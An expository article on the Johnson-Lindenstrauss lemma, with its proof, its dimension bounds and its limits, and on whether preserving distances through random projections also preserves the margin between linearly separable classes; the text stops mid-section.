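# The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections and the separability of classes

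## What are a random projection and a linear class boundary?

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is a theorem about finite sets of points in high-dimensional spaces. For any such set, some linear map takes the points into a space of far fewer dimensions and nearly preserves the distance between every two of them. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved it in 1984. Multiplying the points by a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) filled at random usually works. Computer scientists use the result to speed up searches for similar items. Machine learning researchers also cite it to explain why part of a neural network can do its job with random numbers that training never changes.

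In machine learning the lemma often appears beside a different claim, that data become easier to sort into classes when they have more dimensions. *Rethinking the shape convention of an MLP* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes networks whose input first passes through a fixed random matrix into a wider space, and it justifies this design on two grounds. It cites the lemma for the claim that random matrices preserve the geometry of data, and a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover for the claim that data in a space of high enough dimension are likelier to have a flat boundary between their classes. The paper keeps these grounds separate, but a reader might combine them and conclude that wide random layers make classes easier to separate, because random matrices preserve the structure of data and wide layers raise their dimension.

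Random matrices approximately preserve the distances between data points if the output has enough dimensions. This doesn't imply that they make classes easier to separate. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma's statement doesn't involve classes, and it isn't obvious how a map that roughly preserves every distance could separate two tangled classes. Working out how far the distances between points determine the boundary between classes requires exact definitions.

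### Vectors, distances and random matrices

A data point is a vector, an ordered list of d numbers, and d is its dimension. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. A data set has n such points.

The inner product of two vectors x and y multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results: ⟨x, y⟩ = x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction and zero when they stand at right angles. The length |x| is the square root of ⟨x, x⟩, and the Euclidean distance between two points is the length of their difference, |x − y|. Multiplying out the square gives an identity that connects the two notions:

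|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2⟨x, y⟩

So anyone who knows the lengths can work out the distances from the inner products, or the inner products from the distances.

A linear map is a function f for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and f(cx) = c·f(x) for any number c. Every linear map from d dimensions to m dimensions is multiplication by some matrix with m rows and d columns, and each output number is the inner product of x with one row. Since f(x) − f(y) = f(x − y), the distance between two outputs is the length of the image of the difference vector x − y. So if we know how a linear map changes lengths, we also know how it changes distances.

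A Gaussian random matrix G has entries that someone draws independently from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. A random projection multiplies x by such a matrix and divides by the square root of m:

f(x) = Gx / √m

Dividing by √m keeps the squared length correct on average. For example, the vector x = (3, 4) has length 5. Its inner product with a random row follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 25, so the square of that inner product averages 25. The m squares add up to 25m on average, and dividing the projected vector by √m brings its average squared length back to 25. Any single draw will make the vector somewhat too long or too short, and the lemma relies on large errors being rare.

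Gupta's course notes *Dimension Reduction and the JL Lemma* stress that this recipe does not depend on the data. One can choose the matrix before seeing the points, and it will still work with high probability. The draw does not use the class labels either, so the matrix is not chosen to separate the classes.

Gaussian entries are one choice among several. *Random Projection, Margins, Kernels, and Feature-Selection* (Blum, 2006) lists two others that give the same kind of result: entries that are 1 or −1 at random, and columns that are random unit vectors at right angles to one another. With the second choice, the map is an ordinary geometric projection onto a subspace. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves the lemma this way, projecting the points onto a random m-dimensional subspace and multiplying the result by √(d/m) to make up for the length lost in projection.

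Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) give two meanings of "projection" in *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features*. In the strict sense, a projection matrix U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ sends x to the nearest point of a subspace. That point is still a vector of d numbers, and applying the matrix again changes nothing. A "random projection" in their survey is the simpler map x ↦ Uᵀx, which returns a new list of m numbers, where m depends on the matrix. The map is still called a projection when m exceeds d, and Chen and colleagues speak of "up-projections". A plainer term for a linear map into more dimensions, with nothing nonlinear after it, is "linear expansion".

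### Hyperplanes, hulls and margins

A hyperplane is a flat boundary made up of all points x that satisfy a linear equation ⟨w, x⟩ + b = 0. In two dimensions it is a line, in three a plane, and in d dimensions a flat set of dimension d − 1. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and the number b shifts the boundary away from the origin. The score ⟨w, x⟩ + b is positive on one side and negative on the other. If w has length 1, the absolute value of the score is the distance from x to the boundary.

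Two classes are linearly separable if some w and b give every point of one class a strictly positive score and every point of the other a strictly negative score. The margin γ is the largest possible distance between a separating hyperplane and the nearest point of either class. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, use the same quantity when they require a unit vector and an offset that keep all scores of one class above some positive number and all scores of the other below its negative. Blum instead considers only hyperplanes through the origin and divides each score by the length of x, so his margin is the cosine of an angle and does not depend on the scale of the data.

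Two finite classes are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls do not meet. This criterion avoids testing every possible hyperplane. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For two points the hull is the segment between them, and for three points not on a line it is the filled triangle.

If a hyperplane separates the classes, their convex hulls do not intersect. Each point in a class's hull is a weighted average of points in that class, and its score is the same weighted average of their scores. Every point in the positive class's hull therefore has a positive score and every point in the other hull has a negative score, so no point is in both.

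For the other direction, Chan (2020) sketches the usual construction in lecture slides. Suppose the hulls do not meet, and let p in one hull and q in the other be the closest pair of points. Take w = p − q, and place the hyperplane perpendicular to w through the midpoint of p and q. No point x of p's hull can lie further in the direction of q than p does, because a small step from p towards x would then stay inside the hull and end nearer to q, and p is already the nearest point. All of p's hull is therefore on p's side of the hyperplane, at least as far from it as p is. The same argument applies to q's hull on the other side, so the hyperplane separates the two hulls.

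The construction also gives the widest possible margin, which is half the distance between the hulls. The nearest hull points lie |p − q|/2 from the boundary, and no hyperplane can have a larger margin, because a margin of γ requires the hulls to be at least 2γ apart. This is the geometry behind the support vector machine, an algorithm for finding the boundary with the widest margin. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* derives the equivalence between finding the widest margin and finding the closest hull points, and *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers* describes the best hyperplane as the one that bisects the shortest vector between the hulls.

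### Four points that no line can divide

Two classes with only four points in the plane can be impossible to separate with a straight line. For example, class A could contain (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B could contain (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These are called the XOR points, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

The perceptron, an early model of a neuron, adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, so the only boundary it can draw is a hyperplane. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on its limits, and XOR became the best-known example. Levin (2026) notes in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* that a single threshold unit can compute fourteen of the sixteen logical functions of two inputs, all except XOR and its opposite. Levin uses inputs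 of 0 and 1. Doubling each coordinate and subtracting 1 turns those four points into the ones above without affecting separability, because the operation takes lines to lines.

The hull of class A is the segment from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and the hull of class B is the segment from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Both segments have midpoint (0, 0), so the hulls intersect and, by the hull criterion, no line separates the classes.

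This also follows from the scores. Suppose a line gave both points of class A positive scores, w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b. These add up to 2b, so b would have to be positive. The scores of class B, w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b, also add up to 2b, but both would have to be negative, so b would have to be negative, which is a contradiction. A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly. For example, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 separates (1, 1) from the other three points, which puts (−1, −1) on the same side as class B.

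The classes are not linearly separable because their convex hulls intersect, and the distance between the points is not the cause. Each point is closer to both points of the other class, at distance 2, than to the other point of its own class, at about 2.83. Multiplying all the coordinates by a thousand would put points of opposite classes 2,000 apart, but both hulls would still pass through the origin.

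The gap between individual points is therefore different from the gap between hulls, but the terminology makes them easy to confuse. Dirksen and colleagues call two classes "δ-separated" when every pair of opposite-class points is at least δ apart. The XOR points are 2-separated by that definition but not linearly separable. A linear boundary depends on the gap between the hulls, while the lemma, as usually stated, is about distances between individual points.

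### Layers, width and readouts

A neural network is a chain of layers, and a typical layer does three things to its input x. It multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a vector b of offsets (also known as biases), and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each coordinate of the result:

x ↦ σ(Wx + b)

If W has m rows, the output has m numbers, and m is called the width of the layer. The most common choice of σ is ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W, together with its offset, defines a hyperplane in the input space. With ReLU, the corresponding output is zero on one side of that hyperplane and grows in proportion to the distance from it on the other.

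Without σ the layer is only a linear map and a shift. The nonlinear function matters to the inference under test because a random matrix can make the XOR classes linearly separable when followed by ReLU, but not on its own.

In a random nonlinear layer, W and b stay as drawn instead of being adjusted by training. Dirksen and colleagues give a precise version that later work has adopted, including Liu and Yang's *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026). The entries of W are standard Gaussian, each offset is uniform between −λ and λ for some chosen λ, and the output is scaled by √(2/m). The 2 compensates for ReLU, which halves the average squared size on symmetric inputs.

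A linear readout usually follows the random layer. It computes a score ⟨v, z⟩ + τ from the layer's output z and assigns the class by the score's sign. With more than two classes, it computes one score per class and picks the largest. Training changes only v and τ. With two classes, a readout can classify every point correctly if and only if the layer's outputs are linearly separable. Dirksen and colleagues say that a random network disentangles two classes if it makes them linearly separable with a positive margin.

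*Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods for teaching a model new classes in successive batches without losing the old ones. The methods freeze a large pre-trained network, put a random layer after it, and update only the readout. Designers often make the random layer more than 10,000 units wide to make the classes separable enough, which Li and colleagues trace to a "wider-is-better" theoretical insight. One of these methods, *RanPAC* (2023), is based on the assumption that a flat boundary may divide the classes more easily after a nonlinear random layer has mixed their features.

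The word "nonlinear" in that assumption is easy to miss because "random projection" can refer to either a linear map, to which the lemma applies, or a nonlinear map, to which the lemma as it stands does not. Li and colleagues call the matrix, offsets and nonlinear function together a "random projection layer", and Ghojogh and colleagues use "nonlinear random projection" for a random matrix followed by a nonlinear function. *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) warns that not every layer with random weights performs a random projection, and that networks using random weights to map data into more dimensions mostly do so nonlinearly and in general do not preserve the distances between examples.

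## What does the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma promise, and why is it true?

The lemma began as a tool for a problem in pure mathematics. In *Extensions of Lipschitz Mappings into a Hilbert Space*, Johnson and Lindenstrauss (1984) studied how to extend a function from n points to the whole space without making it much steeper. They measured steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. The outputs lie in a Hilbert space, which is Euclidean space with possibly infinitely many dimensions. If the inputs also come from a Hilbert space, a theorem of Kirszbraun gives an extension with the same constant. If they come from an arbitrary metric space (any set with a sensible notion of distance), the constant may have to grow. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved a conjecture of Marcus and Pisier that it never has to grow by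 more than a factor of order √log n.

Their proof extends the function one coordinate at a time. A function whose outputs are single numbers can be extended without increasing its Lipschitz constant, so extending k output coordinates separately increases the constant by a factor of at most √k. The n known outputs may need n − 1 coordinates, which would make the factor about √n. Johnson and Lindenstrauss therefore first mapped the n outputs into about log n coordinates while hardly changing the distances between them. They then extended each coordinate separately and used Kirszbraun's theorem to return to the original space, which added a further factor of 3.

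Johnson and Lindenstrauss called the dimension-reduction step a "simply stated elementary geometric lemma", and it is now far better known than the extension theorem they used it to prove. *A Simple proof of Johnson-Lindenstrauss extension theorem* proves that theorem in three pages without dimension reduction. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, dates the result to a 1982 conference at Yale, whose proceedings came out in 1984, and both years appear in the literature.

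### The exact statement

Let X be any set of n points in d-dimensional space, and let ε be any number between 0 and 1. Then there is a linear map f into m dimensions, with m = O(ε⁻² log n), such that every two points x and y in X satisfy

(1 − ε)|x − y|² ≤ |f(x) − f(y)|² ≤ (1 + ε)|x − y|²

O(ε⁻² log n) means at most a constant times (log n)/ε², where the constant is the same for all n, d, ε and sets of points.

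The lemma holds for any finite set of points, whether they form tight clusters, fill a ball evenly or lie along a curve. No linear map into fewer than d dimensions can nearly preserve the distances between all points of the space, because it sends some nonzero vector z to zero and so maps x and x + z to the same point. Infinite sets work only if they are small in some other sense. For example, Freksen cites a result that order ε⁻² t log(t/ε) dimensions are enough for all the points of a t-dimensional subspace at once.

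The error ε is relative and applies to squared distances. With ε = 0.1, each distance changes by a factor between √0.9 ≈ 0.95 and √1.1 ≈ 1.05. The same percentage bound holds whether two points are close together or far apart, so distinct points never merge.

The inequality holds for every pair of points, so the lemma bounds the largest error. Principal component analysis, the most common way to reduce dimension, instead picks the subspace that minimizes the average error, and Freksen notes that it may badly distort some distances.

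The target dimension m does not depend on d, so a thousand points need the same m whether they start in ten thousand dimensions or a million. For n points, n − 1 dimensions are always enough, because the points lie in a flat set of at most n − 1 dimensions, and rotating that set into (n − 1)-dimensional space preserves every distance. The lemma replaces n − 1 with a multiple of log n if we allow a small error in the distances.

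Equidistant points illustrate how much allowing a small error in distances can reduce the number of dimensions needed. If n points are exactly the same distance apart, they need n − 1 dimensions. Three such points form a triangle in the plane, and four form a pyramid in space. But as Gupta explains in *Dimension Reduction and the JL Lemma*, m-dimensional space can hold exponentially many unit vectors that are *almost* perpendicular to one another, about exp(cε²m) for some constant c. The squared distance between any two of these vectors is within a factor 1 ± ε of 2. So n nearly equidistant points fit into about (log n)/ε² dimensions, and the lemma extends this to every arrangement of n points.

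The lemma doesn't use class labels. The four XOR points have the same six pairwise distances however we divide them into classes, so the lemma gives the same map and the same inequality whether or not a line can separate the classes.

The lemma is enough for tasks that depend only on the distances between points, such as k-means clustering. K-means divides the points into k groups to minimize the sum of squared distances from each point to the mean of its group. Freksen gives an identity that expresses this cost without the means. For a group of size s, the cost is the sum of |x − y|² over all ordered pairs in the group, divided by 2s. So if f changes every squared distance by a factor of at most 1 ± ε, it changes the cost of every grouping by at most the same factor. The best grouping found in m dimensions, when used in the original space, therefore costs at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the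 true optimum, or 1.22 times for ε = 0.1. This argument doesn't cover boundaries between classes, which may not depend on the distances in the same way.

Inner products also survive, with a weaker kind of accuracy. Suppose that f is linear and that it nearly preserves the length of x + y as well as that of x − y, which is the case if the set also contains −y. Then

|⟨f(x), f(y)⟩ − ⟨x, y⟩| ≤ ε|x||y|

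For vectors of length 1, this follows from the identity 4⟨x, y⟩ = |x + y|² − |x − y|². Each term on the right changes by at most a fraction ε of itself, and |x + y|² + |x − y|² = 2|x|² + 2|y|² = 4, so ⟨x, y⟩ changes by at most ε. The possible error is proportional to the lengths of the vectors, not to their inner product, so two perpendicular unit vectors may come out with an inner product of ε, and a small positive inner product may come out negative.

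### Drawing the matrix before seeing the data

In the lemma, the points come first and the map may be fitted to them. The version that people actually use has the opposite order. For any d, and any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, there is a probability distribution over linear maps into m = O(ε⁻² log(1/δ)) dimensions with the following property: for every fixed vector x, a map drawn from the distribution satisfies

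(1 − ε)|x|² ≤ |f(x)|² ≤ (1 + ε)|x|²

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the distributional Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. Larsen and Nelson, in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, point out that it is a different statement from the lemma, although papers sometimes use one name for both. It concerns a single vector and contains no set of points. It implies the lemma if δ is smaller than one divided by the number of pairs.

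Because the matrix is drawn independently of the data, it also works for data too large to keep in one place, but it has a small chance of failing. Freksen notes that anyone who has the data can remove that chance by checking all the distances and drawing again if any is distorted too much.

The probability 1 − δ applies only to a vector chosen independently of the random matrix. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025) gives the simplest counterexample for vectors chosen with knowledge of the matrix. Anyone who knows a matrix G with m < d can solve Gz = 0 for a nonzero z and scale z to any length, and its image will still have length 0. Every matrix of that shape has such a z, so randomness in the original draw doesn't help.

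An attacker doesn't need to see the matrix. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) studies linear sketches, which are linear maps that compress a vector so that an algorithm can later estimate its length. The paper gives an efficient procedure that submits vectors and uses the answers to find others on which the sketch is wrong with constant probability. The procedure works even if the sketch has almost as many dimensions as the input and unlimited computing time. Training can create a similar dependence without an attacker. If it adjusts the layers in front of a fixed random matrix, the vectors that reach the matrix depend on its entries, and the plain argument no longer applies to them.

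The guarantee also covers new points chosen independently of the matrix, with high probability, because they can be counted among the n from the start. *Optimal terminal dimensionality reduction in Euclidean space* (2018) constructs maps that nearly preserve the distance from each of the n data points to every other point of the space, including points picked later. These maps need only O(ε⁻² log n) dimensions, the same order as in the lemma. They have to be nonlinear, because a linear map would again send some nonzero z to zero and merge a data point x with x + z. They also depend on the data points. *Terminal Embeddings in Sublinear Time* (2021) shows how to compute such a map for a new point without going through the whole data set. It recommends these maps for searches in which later queries depend on earlier answers, where a random projection's guarantee can fail.

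### The proof

Johnson and Lindenstrauss derived the lemma from an inequality about the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, replaced this with elementary probability. Their proof projects onto a random subspace. The steps below use a Gaussian matrix instead, which shortens the algebra a little and gives the same value of m.

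Let f(x) = Gx/√m be the Gaussian random projection of the previous section. Take two different points x and y from the set, and let u = (x − y)/|x − y|, the vector of length 1 that points from y to x. Since f is linear,

|f(x) − f(y)|² / |x − y|² = |f(u)|²

So f preserves this pair's squared distance to within a factor of 1 ± ε exactly when |f(u)|² lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The problem is now to show that f roughly preserves the lengths of n(n − 1)/2 unit vectors, one for each pair.

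Next comes the distribution of |f(u)|². Coordinate i of Gu is the sum gᵢ₁u₁ + … + gᵢ_d u_d. A weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the squared weights, here u₁² + … + u_d² = 1. Each coordinate of Gu is therefore a standard Gaussian number Zᵢ, whatever the direction of u. The dimension d has dropped out of the problem at this point, and it doesn't come back. Different rows of G are independent, so Z₁, …, Z_m are independent as well, and

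|f(u)|² = (Z₁² + … + Z_m²)/m

The sum in the brackets is a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so |f(u)|² has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/m). The vector (3, 4) from the previous section has squared length 25. With m = 200, the standard deviation of its projected squared length is 2.5, so a typical draw gives a value between about 22.5 and 27.5.

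The error must be small for all the pairs at once, so a small standard deviation isn't enough. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, bounds the chance of an error above ε by 2/(mε²). With about n²/2 pairs, m would have to exceed n²/ε² for the bound on the total chance of failure to fall below 1. That is more than the n − 1 dimensions needed to preserve every distance exactly.

The proof needs the fact that large errors are exponentially rare. The standard method, due to Chernoff, is to apply Markov's inequality (a nonnegative variable with mean μ exceeds a with probability at most μ/a) to an exponential of the sum. For any t between 0 and 1/2, the average of exp(tZ²) for a standard Gaussian Z is 1/√(1 − 2t), which follows from one Gaussian integral. The squares are independent, so the averages multiply:

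P(|f(u)|² ≥ 1 + ε) ≤ [e^(−t(1+ε)) / √(1 − 2t)]^m

This holds for every allowed t, so one can pick the best. The minimum is at t = ε/(2(1 + ε)), where the bound becomes

exp(−(m/2)(ε − ln(1 + ε))) ≤ exp(−(m/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3))

The second expression follows from ln(1 + ε) ≤ ε − ε²/2 + ε³/3. The same calculation for vectors that come out too short, with e^(−tZ²) in place of e^(tZ²), gives the smaller bound exp(−mε²/4). Each added dimension therefore reduces the bounds on both kinds of error by a constant factor.

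Finally, suppose that

m ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

Then each of the two bounds is at most exp(−2 ln n) = 1/n², and a single pair fails with probability at most 2/n². By the union bound, the chance that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the individual chances, even though the pairs share points and so are not independent. That sum is at most n(n − 1)/2 × 2/n² = 1 − 1/n, so a random matrix works for all pairs with probability at least 1/n. Since this is more than zero, a matrix that works exists, which proves the lemma.

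The logarithm comes from the last step. There are about n²/2 pairs, and the failure probability for each falls exponentially in m, so m only has to grow like the logarithm of the number of pairs. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) attributes the logarithm to controlling all the pairs together. Squaring the number of points only doubles m.

Dasgupta and Gupta raised the success probability of 1/n by repeating the draw about n times, but it is simpler to make m slightly larger. Replacing 4 ln n by 2 ln(n²/δ) in the condition on m reduces the total chance of failure to δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this makes m 25 percent larger. *Mathematics of Data Science* similarly states the result with a success probability of at least 1 − n^(−τ) for a suitably larger m.

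The actual chance of success is also much higher than 1/n. For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the condition gives m = 7,895. Under the exact chi-squared distribution, a given pair then has roughly a 6 in ten billion chance of failing, far below the bound of 2/n², which is 2 in a hundred million. Summing over the 50 million pairs gives at most about a 3 percent chance that any pair fails, so a single draw will nearly always work.

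Dimitris Achlioptas showed in 2001 that a matrix of random signs needs no larger m than a Gaussian one. The same m also suffices when two thirds of the entries are zero and the rest are √3 or −√3, which saves two thirds of the multiplications. Garivier and Pilliat (2024), in *On Sparsity and Sub-Gaussianity in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, explain both cases with one condition. An entry X with variance 1 must satisfy E[e^(λX)] ≤ e^(λ²/2) for every λ. The right-hand side is the value for a standard Gaussian, so the condition limits how often X takes extreme values. They prove that the m that suffices for Gaussian entries also suffices for any distribution that meets this condition, and that no such distribution can be zero more than two thirds of the time.

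Sparser matrices can still work, but whether they do depends on the data. If most entries of the matrix are zero and the difference x − y has only one nonzero coordinate, the matrix column that multiplies that coordinate may be all zeros. Garivier and Pilliat show that the method works if each difference has enough nonzero coordinates.

### How many dimensions this comes to

The condition in the proof is explicit, so we can calculate m from it. The table shows the smallest whole m that satisfies Dasgupta and Gupta's bound.

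| Number of points n | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 332 | 1,595 | 5,921 |
| 10,000 | 443 | 2,126 | 7,895 |
| 1,000,000 | 664 | 3,189 | 11,842 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 995 | 4,783 | 17,763 |

Going from a thousand points to a billion only triples m, but m grows quickly as ε shrinks. Halving ε roughly quadruples m, and for a million points and ε = 0.01 the bound is above 1.1 million, more than the number of points.

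Some of the entries are useless. A thousand points fit into 999 dimensions with no error, so the values 1,595 and 5,921 in the first row are more than an exact embedding needs. An entry is also useless if m exceeds d. Greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels have d = 784, and for 10,000 of them the bound is below 784 only in the column for ε = 0.5, which allows distances to shrink by 29 percent or grow by 22 percent. For data of moderate dimension, the lemma often gives no reduction at any reasonable precision. It is more useful for data with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, such as word counts. Freksen takes the vocabulary of English to be about 171,000 words, so a text represented by its word counts has that many coordinates.

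Published constants differ enough to matter when choosing m. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) lists several, including a textbook bound of 20 ln n/ε². For 10,000 points and ε = 0.1, that bound gives 18,421, more than twice the figure in the table. Garivier and Pilliat's formula, 8 ln n/(ε² − ε³), gives 8,187 and holds for both sign and Gaussian matrices. They also observe that 8 is the best leading constant this kind of proof can produce. In the Gaussian case, keeping ε − ln(1 + ε) instead of simplifying it in the last step lowers the value for ε = 0.5 from 443 to 390. *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (2010) uses the exact distribution of the projected distances instead of the exponential bound, and needs 13 to 30 percent fewer dimensions than earlier results.

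These numbers are all sufficient, but a particular data set may allow a smaller m. Someone who has the data can try one and measure the distortion directly.

### Whether any map can do better

Johnson and Lindenstrauss already knew that no map, random or not, can avoid the factor log n. A short volume argument shows why. Suppose a map takes n points at distance 1 from one another to points whose distances all lie between 1/2 and 3/2. Balls of radius 1/4 around the image points don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 7/4 around any one of the image points. In m dimensions the large ball has 7^m times the volume of a small one, so n can be at most 7^m, and m must be at least ln n/ln 7. The argument doesn't use linearity, so the bound also holds for nonlinear maps.

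The dependence on ε took much longer to settle. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that some sets need at least order ε⁻² log n/log(1/ε) dimensions, which falls short of the lemma's bound by a factor of log(1/ε). Larsen and Nelson closed this gap for linear maps. It remained possible that nonlinear maps could do better, because on some sets they do. For example, if all the points are nearly perpendicular unit vectors and ε is very small, a placement based on error-correcting codes needs fewer dimensions than the lemma gives.

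Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, then proved a lower bound that holds for all maps, linear or not. For almost the whole useful range of ε (above roughly 1/√n and 1/√d), there is a set of n points in d dimensions that cannot be mapped into fewer than order ε⁻² log n dimensions with distortion ε.

Their proof is a counting argument. The sets they use consist of the origin, the d unit vectors along the coordinate axes, and many further vectors, each the sum of k chosen axis vectors divided by √k. With k = 1/(256ε²), the inner product of such a vector with an axis vector is 16ε if that axis vector is in the sum and 0 if it isn't. A map with distortion ε changes each of these inner products by at most 4ε, so a gap of at least 8ε remains, and the images determine which axis vectors are in each sum. This is still true if the images are rounded as coarsely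 as the gap allows, which leaves about nm bits for n points in m dimensions. If m were much smaller than ε⁻² log n, that would be too few bits to distinguish all the possible choices of sums.

The theorem is about the worst sets and doesn't imply that a typical data set needs this many dimensions. Points near a subspace of low dimension can do with fewer. It does rule out a general method that beats random projection by more than a constant factor, with one exception at very small ε, where Larsen and Nelson's bound has log(ε²n) in place of log n. They conjectured that the true answer in all cases is of order

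min{d, n − 1, ε⁻² log(2 + ε²n)}

Alon and Klartag proved that no map can do better than this. Jain proved in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (August 2026) that a linear map always achieves it, which settles the conjecture. For fixed ε, the new bound is of the same order as the old one as the number of points grows, but it is of lower order when ε is close to 1/√n. For example, if ε²n is about log n, the old bound gives order n dimensions, which is no reduction, and the new one gives order n log log n/log n.

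Jain's map repeatedly halves the dimension. In each round, a random process gradually moves a symmetric matrix that records the squared length of every difference x − y towards a matrix of half the rank. Once a length has changed as much as the round allows, the process holds it fixed and continues in the remaining directions. In a round from 2r dimensions to r, it can fix about r² lengths this way. A Gaussian matrix has to preserve all n²/2 lengths by chance, and its error in such a round is of order √(log n/r). Jain's error is of order √(log(2 + n/r)/r), and the errors of successive rounds add up to at most a constant times the last one. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found this construction after Jain had reformulated the problem and pointed the model to related literature. The model had already produced essentially the same proof for Or Zamir, with less mathematical guidance.

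The improved map depends on the points, because the process that builds it tracks their distances. It can't replace a matrix that someone draws before seeing any data. For matrices drawn in advance, any distribution that keeps each fixed vector's squared length within a factor of 1 ± ε with probability 1 − δ needs order ε⁻² log(1/δ) dimensions, as long as d is at least that large. Freksen credits this lower bound to Kane, Meka and Nelson and, independently, to Jayram and Woodruff. The Gaussian matrix reaches it up to a constant factor.

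## If distances are preserved, is the boundary between classes preserved too?

The distances between the points of a data set determine the distance between the convex hulls of its two classes. The distances and labels alone therefore determine whether a hyperplane can separate the classes, and with what margin. A map that preserved every distance exactly would also preserve the margin. The maps in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma introduce small errors, so we need to know how large these errors can be before classes with a given margin may stop being separable.

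### From distances between points to the distance between hulls

Take points x₁, …, x_n and weights μ₁, …, μ_n that add up to zero. Then

|Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ|² = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ μᵢμⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ|²

This follows from expanding each squared distance on the right as |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. The terms with |xᵢ|² add up to Σᵢ μᵢ|xᵢ|² times Σⱼ μⱼ, which is zero because Σⱼ μⱼ = 0, and the terms with |xⱼ|² vanish in the same way. Only the inner products remain, and Σᵢ Σⱼ μᵢμⱼ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the squared length of Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ.

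Now let p be a point in the hull of class A and q a point in the hull of class B. Each is a weighted average of its class, so p − q is a sum of data points in which the weights of class A add up to 1 and those of class B to −1. All the weights together add up to zero, and the identity gives

|p − q|² = M_AB − ½M_A − ½M_B

Here M_AB is the weighted average of the squared distances between the classes, and M_A and M_B are the averages within each class, including each point's distance of 0 to itself. In the XOR example, with equal weights, M_AB is 4. The two points of a class are at squared distance 8, but half of the pairs join a point to itself, so M_A and M_B are also 4. The result is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, as expected, since both hulls contain the origin.

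Suppose a map f has distortion ε on the data, and let Δ be the largest distance between any two data points. The identity also holds for the images f(xᵢ) with the same weights, even if f is not linear. Each squared distance changes by at most εΔ². The absolute values of the weights add up to 2, so the absolute values of their pairwise products add up to 4, and |p − q|² changes by at most ½ × 4 × εΔ² = 2εΔ². This holds for every choice of weights, so the squared distance between the two hulls also changes by at most 2εΔ².

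### Which margins survive, and which can appear

A margin of γ means that the hulls are 2γ apart. After the map, their squared distance is at least 4γ² − 2εΔ², which is positive if

ε < 2γ²/Δ²

A near-isometry keeps the classes separable if the margin is wide enough compared with the diameter of the data. If the margin is a tenth of the diameter, any distortion below 0.02 is small enough.

A similar condition applies to inner products. Suppose a linear map changes the inner product of any two data points, and the squared length of each point, by at most η. Then |p − q|² changes by at most 4η, and the classes stay separable if η < γ². McVay, Liu and Narayanan (2022), in *On Linear Separability under Linear Compression with Applications to Hard Support Vector Machine*, prove this condition for whole probability distributions, which may have infinitely many possible points. They also bound the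 test error of a support vector machine trained on the compressed data by the usual bound for the original data, divided by √(1 − η/γ²), where γ is the margin on the original training set.

In *Random projections for linear programming*, Vu, Poirion and Liberti (2017) derive a similar condition for linear programs, which are problems of finding the best solution to a set of linear constraints. The constraints have a solution exactly when one vector lies in a convex set spanned by others. The paper proves that a point at distance s from a convex hull, and at most D from its corners, stays outside the hull after a random projection if the distortion is below s²/D². It also remarks that the proof extends to two disjoint polytopes (the hulls of finite sets of points).

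The bound of 2εΔ² also limits what a near-isometry can do for classes that are not separable. If the hulls meet, their squared distance is zero before the map and at most 2εΔ² after it, so the new margin is at most

Δ√(ε/2)

For the XOR points Δ is √8, so with ε = 0.1 this cap is about 0.63. Using the actual distances instead of Δ gives a smaller cap. The average squared distance between the classes can grow to at most 4(1 + ε), and the average within each class can shrink to no less than 4(1 − ε). The squared distance between the midpoints of the two classes is therefore at most 4(1 + ε) − 4(1 − ε) = 8ε. The margin is at most half the distance between the midpoints, so it is at most √(2ε), or about 0.45 for ε = 0.1.

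A map into three dimensions reaches this limit:

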